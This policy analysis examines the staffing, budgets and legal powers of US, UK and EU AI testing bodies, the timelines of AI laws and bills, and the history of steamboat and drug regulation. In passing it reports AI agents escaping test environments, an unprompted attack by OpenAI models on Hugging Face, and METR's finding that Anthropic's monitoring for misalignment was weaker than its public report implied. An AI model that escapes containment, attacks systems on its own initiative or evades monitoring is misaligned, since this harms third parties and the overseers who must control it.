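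The halt was partial. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out in July, as did *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two bodies wrote before the developer, Moonshot AI, released the model for download. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop cyberattacks. Both assessments concern Chinese models, but according to Khanna, CAISSI had stopped publishing what it learned about propaganda and censorship even in those models, although the administration had told it in its own AI plan to study the subject and publish where appropriate. By November 8, the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

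The rules for testing are secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finished in August, but not released, a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding the framework is or whether companies comply with it.

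Good testers can still have little influence on government decisions. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that CAISSI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the president's advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders competed over the decision, and the evaluations seem to have had little effect on it. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to act on CAISSI's findings.

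In October the administration planned to bring CAISSI closer to the people who make such decisions. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices.

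Critics fear that the White House will politicize decisions about threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the change could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos and Fable episode somewhat supports the second view, because advice from an obscure office in the Commerce Department apparently didn't reach the people making the decisions.

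However, the White House's involvement probably isn't new. A senior Commerce official told The Information that the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage CAISSI jointly about six months earlier, which would be around April. If so, the White House was already helping to run CAISSI when it lost two directors and stopped publishing, so its involvement didn't prevent those setbacks.

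Both readings could be right, since officials could pay more attention to CAISI's advice while the public learns less about it. That would help the government make decisions but make it harder for outsiders to notice bad ones. The arrangement is also informal, so the current or next president could reverse it without asking Congress.

CAISSI's budget is the best evidence against a simple decline. The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought its 2026 resources to about $15 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the regular budget slightly higher, at $11 million, and shows that the administration asked Congress for $28 million for 2027. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million, so CAISSI was a clear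 priority.

In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISSI a legal basis and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISSI needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISSI would need. The legal basis might matter more than the extra money, because it would make CAISSI harder to abolish, so specialists could join with some confidence that their jobs would last.

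### Britain's institute

Britain shows that a government can build expertise quickly when it wants to. It set up a task force on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into a permanent institute, AISI, later that year. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million to give in research grants. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, CAISI, and almost six times the funding. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of AISI's, apparently without counting the loan.

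Britain's AISI cannot compel companies to do anything. Its influence comes from useful findings and good connections. Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that handles communications and codes. He took over in September 2025, so AISI, like CAISI, has gone a long time without a permanent head. This seems to have done AISI little harm, which suggests that CAISI's trouble comes more from its unsettled mandate than from the empty post.

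Britain plans to spend less on AISI for the rest of the decade. In October 2025, its science department, DSIT (2025), gave AISI's budget as £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the following four years. It described this as enough "to maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16 percent less than £66 million did in 2025/26.

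Under DSIT's plan, ministers expected to keep AISI at roughly its present size through years when some forecasters expect transformative AI, even though the department's overall research budget grows in real terms over the period. Funding for ARIA, an agency that backs high-risk research, rises from £184 million to £400 million. DSIT says its figures are only a guide and that it may move money between programs, so AISI could still receive more.

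### The AI Office

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had the legal right to demand access to frontier models, which neither of the other two bodies has, but it is short of staff. Stan reports that its evaluation unit, which has to deal with the largest AI companies in the world, had 36 people when that right took effect.

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the number of officials to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. It predicts that officials will mostly follow up complaints, rather than inspect companies systematically, until the team reaches about half the requested size. This is one commentator's guess, but it fits the way small regulators often work. A regulator that depends on complaints will also tend to miss dangers that only the company can see, because nobody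 outside knows enough to complain.

| Testing body | Size in 2026 | What may come next | Can it compel access to a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan | $28 million requested for 2027; $20 million a year in a House bill | No |
| AISI | £60 million planned for 2026/27; over 100 technical staff | £60 million a year to 2029/30 | No |
| AI Office | 36 evaluation staff | Outside experts ask for 160 by 2030 | Yes, since August 2026 |

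### Whether expertise is growing

The second and third premises hold only if expertise grows. Budgets and staff numbers are crude measures of expertise, but they are the ones available, and so far they have not grown steadily. CAISSI's regular budget was flat for three years while AI models advanced a great deal. Britain's equivalent budget is due to fall slightly and then stay level.

Even the hopeful figures imply slower growth than in the previous section's example, where danger doubled every six months and so quadrupled each year. If the AI Office reached 160 evaluation staff at the end of 2030, their number would have doubled about every two years. The American request for 2027 would multiply CAISSI's budget by two and a half in a single year. Even if Congress repeated that increase every year, the budget would grow more slowly than danger does in the example. In November, after the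 new fiscal year had begun, the Associated Press still gave CAISSI's budget as $10 million a year.

Expertise can grow without more money, though. Testers who have studied ten models will probably study the eleventh better, and they can reuse their software. They may also be able to hand routine work to AI systems. But tests become more demanding as models improve, since a model that can work for days takes longer to examine than one that answers a question in seconds. Salaries in the industry are also rising, so a flat budget may be barely enough to maintain the current quality of testing.

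Britain's record looks more like rapid construction followed by a plateau than steady learning. A government that has built a respected institute can feel it has dealt with the problem, and the officials who write the next budget then ask what it costs to keep the institute running. This counts against the second premise, because it suggests that growth depends on political attention, which may have moved elsewhere.

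Political attention can also return quickly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that legislative change comes in short bursts with long pauses between them. He thinks interest in strengthening CAISSI may suddenly surge after "some scary thing happens". In July, within days of the Hugging Face attack's disclosure, Obernolte cited it as a reason for urgency. If Bullock is right, the budgets of 2026 are a poor guide to those of 2030, because a serious incident could change them quickly. But the new money would have to come early enough to be useful, since experienced testers take time to develop and most of the people the government would want to hire would already have jobs at AI companies.

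The American record is also hard to describe as slow progress from a low base. CAISI lost directors, its public voice and some of its visible independence in the same months that AI agents began to escape from test environments. Political decisions caused these losses, and a larger budget would not have prevented them. A government can take years to build capacity and lose it in weeks, especially when it consists of a few dozen people who could leave for better-paid work at any time.

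### What companies choose to show

A skilled testing body may still lack most of the relevant facts. Testing a finished model shows what it can do under the tester's conditions, but not how the company uses it internally, how closely staff watch it, or what went wrong during training. Only the company knows these things, and it decides how much to tell the testers.

In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, or unintended goals, in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

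Anthropic showed METR some examples that it had left out of the public version of its report. METR concluded from these examples that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful official who read only the public version would therefore have overestimated one of the main safeguards. Better training would not have helped, because the report lacked the examples the official needed to judge the monitoring accurately.

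This is one review of one company, and Anthropic deserves some credit for showing its critics unflattering material. A company with more to hide might have shown them less. METR also had no legal power to demand access, and a government body that relies on voluntary agreements is in much the same position. Companies may well tell CAISI or AISI more than they tell a nonprofit, but outsiders have no good way to check.

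METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It relied much less on the company's safeguards or training. Limited abilities become a weaker reason for reassurance as models grow more capable. Unless safeguards and outside scrutiny improve in the meantime, neither METR nor a government body using the same methods could give the same reassurance about a much stronger model.

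### The expertise of security agencies

Governments have far more expertise in some neighboring fields, such as cryptography. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and did not publicly name the affected algorithms. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

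The US government also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that the agency confirmed the discovery was new, valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat. Few organizations could have made that judgment with authority. AI had helped produce the research, and the inventors were keeping it secret.

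The security agencies have most of what CAISSI lacks. They employ specialists for whole careers, give them clearances and secure laboratories, and have a mission that changes little from one government to the next. They can also keep discoveries secret, so companies have less reason to fear that sharing them will help competitors or criminals. The executive order of June 2026 draws on these strengths by putting the agencies in charge of classified testing for hacking ability. Because of their role, CAISSI's budget understates the US government's capacity to test AI, by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate.

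The example has limits. Two companies, not the agencies, found the weaknesses and chose to report them, so even here the government depended on what companies were willing to share. A weakness in cryptography is also unusually easy to verify, because a mathematician can check the argument or run the attack. No equivalent check exists for whether a model has hidden goals, and METR could offer only a best guess even with access to unpublished evidence.

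Expertise in 2026 was therefore very uneven. Officials could judge a broken cipher with confidence, and they could measure hacking ability fairly well if they had enough access and computing power. They were much weaker on misalignment, where the science is immature and companies hold the best evidence. The first premise, that oversight is weak when transformative AI arrives, is strongest for the dangers of misalignment.

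The security agencies also offer some support for the second premise, since they show that a government can build deep technical expertise and keep it through many changes of leadership. But GCHQ traces its history to 1919 and the NSA to 1952, so they built their strength in cryptography over generations. Testing bodies will have much less time, even if transformative AI arrives as late as 2050.

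## How long it takes to make and enforce rules

Of the three testing bodies, only the AI Office can legally demand access to a company's model, and the European Union took more than five years to give it that power. A new rule usually goes through several stages before anyone enforces it. Officials draft a proposal, and legislators bargain over it. Statutes tend to be general, so an agency writes detailed rules, and standards bodies settle technical questions such as how to measure a system's accuracy. Companies get a grace period to prepare. Once enforcement starts, they can challenge the agency in court, and judges may narrow the rule or strike it down.

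### Five years of the EU AI Act

The European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The table below counts months from the proposal. Its last two rows concern "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices.

| Step | Date | Months after the proposal |
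|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Parliament and member states agree on a text | December 2023 | 32 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties on general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 51 |
| AI Office can enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | 63 |
| AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | August 24, 2026 | 64 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin | December 2027 | 79 |
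| Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products begin | August 2028 | 87 |

Bargaining took about half of the 64 months between the proposal of the EU AI Act and the first requests for information. Formal approval and publication took almost eight more. The other two years were grace periods written into the act. Companies had to follow the rules on general-purpose models from August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

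OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face twelve days before the Commission's powers began, so the Commission could not yet use them to respond. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

But both sides also used the time to prepare. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, describes supervision during the grace period as very cooperative. The AI Office sent its first requests for information only 22 days after its powers began. Companies whose models pose what the act calls systemic risk received extra questions.

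The powers themselves are strong. Gao lists the right to demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix a problem, and have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer a request for information is itself an offense.

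A request for information is only the first step in enforcement, though, and a company can appeal a fine. The Commission fined Google in June 2017 for favoring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court did not give its final ruling until September 2024. Google had to change its practices in the meantime, so a long appeal does not necessarily delay compliance, but the extent of the Commission's powers remained uncertain for those seven years.

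For general-purpose models, it makes more sense to count from when they first needed oversight. If that was November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, the regulatory lag was 44 months. With a lag that long, the oversight gap in the fixed-lag model described earlier would be about 13 if danger doubled every year, and about 160 if it doubled every six months.

The lag would probably have been longer if the EU had not already been working on a bill. If the Commission had started a new proposal in November 2022 and taken another 64 months, the first requests would have gone out in March 2028. Adding general-purpose models to the existing bill was messy and nearly derailed the final negotiations, but it may have saved a year and a half or more.

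### A second law, and nineteen missing contact points

The EU took much less time to amend the AI Act than to make it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, and by August 2026 the amendments had become law. They included a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, about a year after the proposal.

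This is some of the better evidence for the second premise, that oversight grows stronger after a slow start. The first law in a field has to define its terms, create an office and settle who is in charge, and later laws can reuse all of that. The ban was also an easy case because the harm was already visible and no company wanted to defend it in public. A rule that delayed the release of a profitable model would meet far more resistance.

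The EU postponed other rules just as quickly. The Omnibus moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for systems inside regulated products to August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's proposal tied the delay to technical standards and arrangements for checking that products meet them. A manufacturer cannot easily prove that its system is accurate enough until someone decides how to measure accuracy and who will check it.

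The postponement doesn't affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, but national authorities, not the AI Office, supervise most high-risk systems. Each member state had to give the Commission a single contact point by August 2, 2025. Only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a parliamentary briefing that Gao cites. The Hellenic Copyright Organization, summarizing a Commission announcement, notes that enforcement depends on member states naming the national authorities and giving them enough resources.

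A government can name a contact point with little more than a letter. Seven months after the deadline, 19 governments had not done so, so it seems unlikely that many of them had hired people who could inspect a hospital's diagnostic software.

### Fast American measures

The United States has moved much faster than Europe, mostly by asking companies to cooperate. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build the classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework under which developers would submit their models.

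Under the framework, the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the order allowed 90 days for review. Thirty days may be enough for a first look, since CAISI needed less for GLM-5.2. But it is a short time to look for rare failures or hidden goals, especially if several companies finish models in the same month.

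The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models first. This would take some time, but it would add a check that doesn't depend on one official.

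The second measure is a voluntary accord that Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed on September 29. It contains four safety commitments, none of them with a date. By mid-October, the White House task force in charge of the accord, the Super Intelligence Force, had adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force also told AI companies to report incidents in which their models went rogue.

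Deadlines followed on December 3, when each company agreed to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of the year. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), who reports these terms in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

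If the companies keep to this schedule, they will have internal standards four months after signing the accord. Europe took 51 months to go from a proposal to binding duties on general-purpose models. But the accord carries no penalty for missing a date, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The companies also write the standards themselves, and Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

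Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, is more hopeful about such arrangements. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he argues that self-regulation can work if companies cooperate closely with the government and others. That is plausible for hacking, where a dangerous model also threatens its developer's customers, but less so where a safety measure would mainly benefit strangers and make the company lose its lead.

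### State laws

American states have passed binding laws fairly quickly. California's governor signed SB 53, a law on frontier models, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The state attorney general can seek $1 million per violation, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

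SB 53 was California's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Legislators introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. California had a frontier law in effect 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced, still far less time than the EU took. One reason is that SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A state can order a company to publish its safety plan without first deciding what a good plan contains, so it needs no technical standards and few inspectors. The state learns a good deal this way but has little power to stop a dangerous model.

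Courts can also strike down state laws, and Congress can override them. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the US Justice Department has intervened in a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Until recently, the main proposals in Congress would have overridden state laws on frontier models, at least for a time.

### The bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill to give CAISI a legal basis, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal AI law that would override state laws. According to the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), he persuaded Lori Trahan, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. In June 2026 they released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it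 within hours.

TensorFeed argued that the draft would weaken the country's strongest binding obligations for three years by replacing California's penalties with duties that had no clear sanction. This may overstate the loss, since *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says that companies would have faced civil penalties and court injunctions.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and placed heavier duties on larger companies. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, estimates that about five companies would be in the top group, which would have to hire a licensed outside organization for continuous assessment.

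A fixed threshold like this can become outdated in the way Marchant describes. If developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, new companies could build dangerous systems without crossing the threshold. Congress could avoid this by letting an agency adjust the threshold, but each adjustment might require its own rulemaking.

In August, a House Democrat called for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By September 17, House committees had approved 11 AI bills since the start of the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

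By early December, Congress had three major proposals to consider, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.

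The SAFE AI Act is the strongest bill. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the government could limit how fast a company's models become more capable. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The bill also includes civil penalties and lets states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

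| Measure | What it lets government do | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Test covered models up to 30 days before their release to trusted partners, if the developer agrees | Framework due in August 2026 | In force |
| September accord | Ask six companies to hire auditors and set internal standards | December 2026 and January 2027 | Signed, voluntary |
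| California's SB 53 | Require safety plans and incident reports, and seek penalties | Since January 2026 | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Block dangerous models, relying on outside verifiers | After enactment | Revised bill, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse permission to release a model | After enactment | Announced December 3, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Test models inside companies, set safety standards and block releases | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months | Discussion draft |

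None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which may help, since most of the sponsors are Democrats. The president could still veto any bill that passes.

If Congress moved quickly by its own standards and the president signed the SAFE AI Act on July 1, 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, on January 1, 2029. If danger doubled every six months, it would grow eightfold in that time. Christiano's three-year period of high risk ends in November 2029.

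The emergency power would help in the meantime, but only if the commerce secretary knew that a model was dangerous. Most of the evaluators who could tell the secretary this would arrive later. Until then, the secretary would depend on what companies volunteered, the results of the NSA's classified tests, and incidents that became public.

The process would continue after the start date. American agencies normally publish a proposed rule, collect public comments, answer the important ones and then publish a final version. Companies can sue to block it. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. This makes it riskier for Congress to use broad terms such as "unacceptable danger" and let the regulator define them. Precise terms are safer in court but go out of date sooner.

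### Whether existing law is enough

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that people seeking new AI laws overestimate how far behind existing law is. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents that bear on AI. Agencies can already act against deceptive products and order recalls, and courts can award damages.

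He also defends waiting. In finance, a real option is the right, but not the duty, to make an investment later. It is valuable because the investor may learn something in the meantime. A government that delays a new rule keeps a similar option. It can write a better rule once it knows which problems are real, whereas regulating today may lock in a mistake.

Existing law has a large advantage in speed, and for many ordinary harms the regulatory lag may be close to zero. A bank that uses AI to turn down loan applicants because of their race is breaking laws that are decades old. The Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models show that governments can apply old powers to even the most advanced systems. Consumer protection law might also make voluntary pledges somewhat enforceable, because American regulators can treat a broken public promise as deception.

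The argument is much weaker for harms that nobody can undo. Courts mostly award compensation after an injury, and the prospect of paying it is supposed to make companies careful. But a company can't pay more than it has. If an AI-assisted pandemic did $10 trillion of damage and the developer was worth $500 billion, the developer would bear at most a twentieth of the loss. It would have too little reason to prevent the disaster, even if the courts worked perfectly and were certain to find it liable. After a permanent loss of human control over AI, there might be no working courts.

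Rinehart's comparison with finance also depends on the government still being able to use its options to regulate after waiting. Some of these options expire when a developer does something irreversible, such as publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download.

Harms that are hard to trace raise a separate problem, because an injured person usually has to show who caused the harm to win damages. Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model, modifies it, uses it with two other models to break into a hospital's computer systems, and deletes the records. The hospital may never learn which models were involved, let alone prove that any one developer was careless.

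The difficulty of tracing harm to a developer weakens deterrence even when companies can afford to pay damages. Suppose a developer could spend $200 million on safeguards that would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, for a net gain to society of $800 million. If victims can trace only one case in ten, the safeguards would save the developer only $100 million in expected damages, so a company that thinks only about money would skip them. Courts could in principle make up for this by awarding ten times the damage in the cases that victims do trace, but they rarely award close to that much.

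It can also be unclear whether anyone has broken the law. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That fits a criminal who instructs a model to break in, but not a case like the Hugging Face attack, where no one had told the models to do so. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule for models' unintended actions is meant to close this gap.

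Rinehart writes that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. If so, the government needs to see what companies are building, and existing law gives it little right to do that. Liability and recall powers mostly apply after someone has noticed a problem. His argument is therefore stronger against detailed safety standards than against incident reporting, inspection or whistleblower protection, which all help a government detect danger and are easy to repeal if they prove useless.

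Liability can also support new rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing OpenAI's proposed framework for federal oversight, treats liability for severe harms as the backstop that would give companies a reason to meet their other obligations. A developer that could be sued for hiding a test result has a reason to report it even if inspectors rarely visit.

### Late laws and laws without means

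A law can fail because it comes too late or because nobody can carry it out. The AI Act has had both problems. Its rules on general-purpose models came late, 44 months after ChatGPT, and most governments missed its deadline for national contact points.

The Institute for Security and Technology gives an example of a law without the means to carry it out. OpenAI's framework would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time.

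Suppose five companies each release a model every two months, for a total of 30 models a year. If CAISI has one team and each evaluation takes a month, it can evaluate 12 of them, or 40 percent, and the other 18 go on sale without an evaluation. A second team would raise the number to 24, or 80 percent. If the companies then released models twice as often, the two teams would again evaluate only 40 percent, even though the law had not changed.

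The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills propose using outside verifiers, but someone would still have to found these organizations, license them and check that they don't go easy on the companies they assess. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five leading companies, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private verifiers.

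Shortening a grace period brings a law into force sooner but can leave the agency without the means to enforce it. Congress could cut the SAFE AI Act's grace period from 18 months to six, but CAISI would then have a third of the time to recruit evaluators, get them security clearances and write standards. The AI Office had a year to prepare and was still short of staff when its powers began. It might be better to fund the hiring before the law passes, so that the delay in Congress is not followed by a second delay at the agency.

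The difference also matters for the second and third premises. A late law fits the claim that oversight starts weak and improves, because the danger goes unregulated for a while and then a working rule takes effect. But a law without the means to enforce it stays weak until someone funds enforcement. Until then, a company can truthfully say it complies with the law even though no official has ever examined its models.

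Britain has the opposite problem, because its institute has experienced testers but no power to compel anyone. Britain may be better placed to respond quickly, since an alarmed parliament can create the missing powers in a few weeks, but this only helps if parliament becomes alarmed before the harm is done.

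## How oversight of earlier technologies developed

Legislatures have often created powers over a new technology only after it has killed people. This history is the main evidence for the second premise, that oversight grows stronger after a technology arrives. The table below covers six technologies and dates each one's arrival from its first commercial or public use. Some dates of first harm are approximate because nobody kept careful records of early accidents.

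| Technology | First use | First serious harm | First statute | First body able to inspect or forbid | Later capacity or results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats (US) | 1807 | Fatal boiler explosion in Ohio, 1816 | 1838 | Local inspectors, 1838; a federal service with proper tests, 1852 | About 8 explosions per billion person-miles in 1848–52, about 2 in 1853–60 |
| Drugs (US) | Before independence | Deaths from patent medicines, 19th century | 1906 | Bureau of Chemistry, 1906; review before sale, 1938 | One person in the drug laboratory in 1903, over 2,200 staff by 2006 |
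| Cars (US) | 1890s | 26 deaths in 1899 | 1966 | The agency that became NHTSA, 1966 | 5.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966, 1.1 in 2025 |
| Civil nuclear power (US) | 1957 | Three Mile Island meltdown, 1979 (no confirmed deaths) | 1946 and 1954 | Atomic Energy Commission, before civil use began | Resident inspectors at every plant after 1979 |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1972 | None known | None; federal guidelines in 1976 | National Institutes of Health, through its grants, 1976 | Rules relaxed from 1978 |
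| Social media | 1997 | Disputed | Germany, 2017; EU, 2022 | European Commission, 2023 | First EU fine in December 2025 |

### Steamboat boilers

Congress first considered a boiler safety bill in 1824, after the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor and killed 13 people, but did not pass it. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60. Congress still passed no safety law, though the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded. The Senate had passed a bill by early 1838, and the House passed it after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati that April, killing 151 people.

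The 1838 steamboat act was the first U.S. federal safety regulation, and it worked badly. It required inspectors to be skilled and to have no stake in the manufacture of engines or boilers, but it set no standard for boilers to meet. Inspectors' only pay for the work was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each inspection. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), inspections were often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent. Even a careful inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure.

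Congress tried again to regulate steamboats in 1852. Inspectors now had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. The government paid the inspectors, who could order repairs at any time and license engineers and pilots. *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (Stein, 1992) notes that nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system.

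The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act. That number may be too high, since figures from Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the Mississippi and its tributaries in all of 1852.

Langlois and colleagues estimated how many people traveled on the western rivers and how far, so they could measure explosions relative to traffic. Their yearly figures average about 23 explosions per billion person-miles in the five years before the 1838 act (1833–37) and 10 in the five years after it (1839–43). But the rate had been falling since the 1820s, and when the economists accounted for that trend, they found no effect of the act.

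The 1852 act did make a difference. The rate fell from about 8 in 1848–52 to about 2 in 1853–60. The economists calculate that if the earlier trend had continued, the rate after 1852 would have been about 2.7 times as high as it was. They also tested for a break in the trend in 1848 or 1850 instead, and found nothing significant.

Some of the improvement may have had other causes. Just before 1852, owners began to fit pumps that kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat was docked, which was when most explosions happened. Knowledge was also spreading. The Franklin Institute's report had a print run of 500, and few people on the rivers knew of it, but in 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a new report that quoted it at length. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have saved more lives than government rules.

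Steamboat travel became much safer per mile, yet the total number of deaths rose. Explosions killed 88 people in 1825–29 and 402 in 1856–60, when traffic on the western rivers was about 30 times as heavy. A passenger deciding whether to board cares about the risk per mile, but for a catastrophe that would harm everyone, what matters is the total risk, which can rise while each use of a technology becomes safer.

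### Drugs

Drug regulation is the best example of oversight that started weak and kept growing. The government's chief agricultural chemist recommended a national food and drug law in 1880. Congress defeated the resulting bill, and over the next 25 years members introduced more than 100 others, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. (The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, the successor to the agriculture department's Bureau of Chemistry.)

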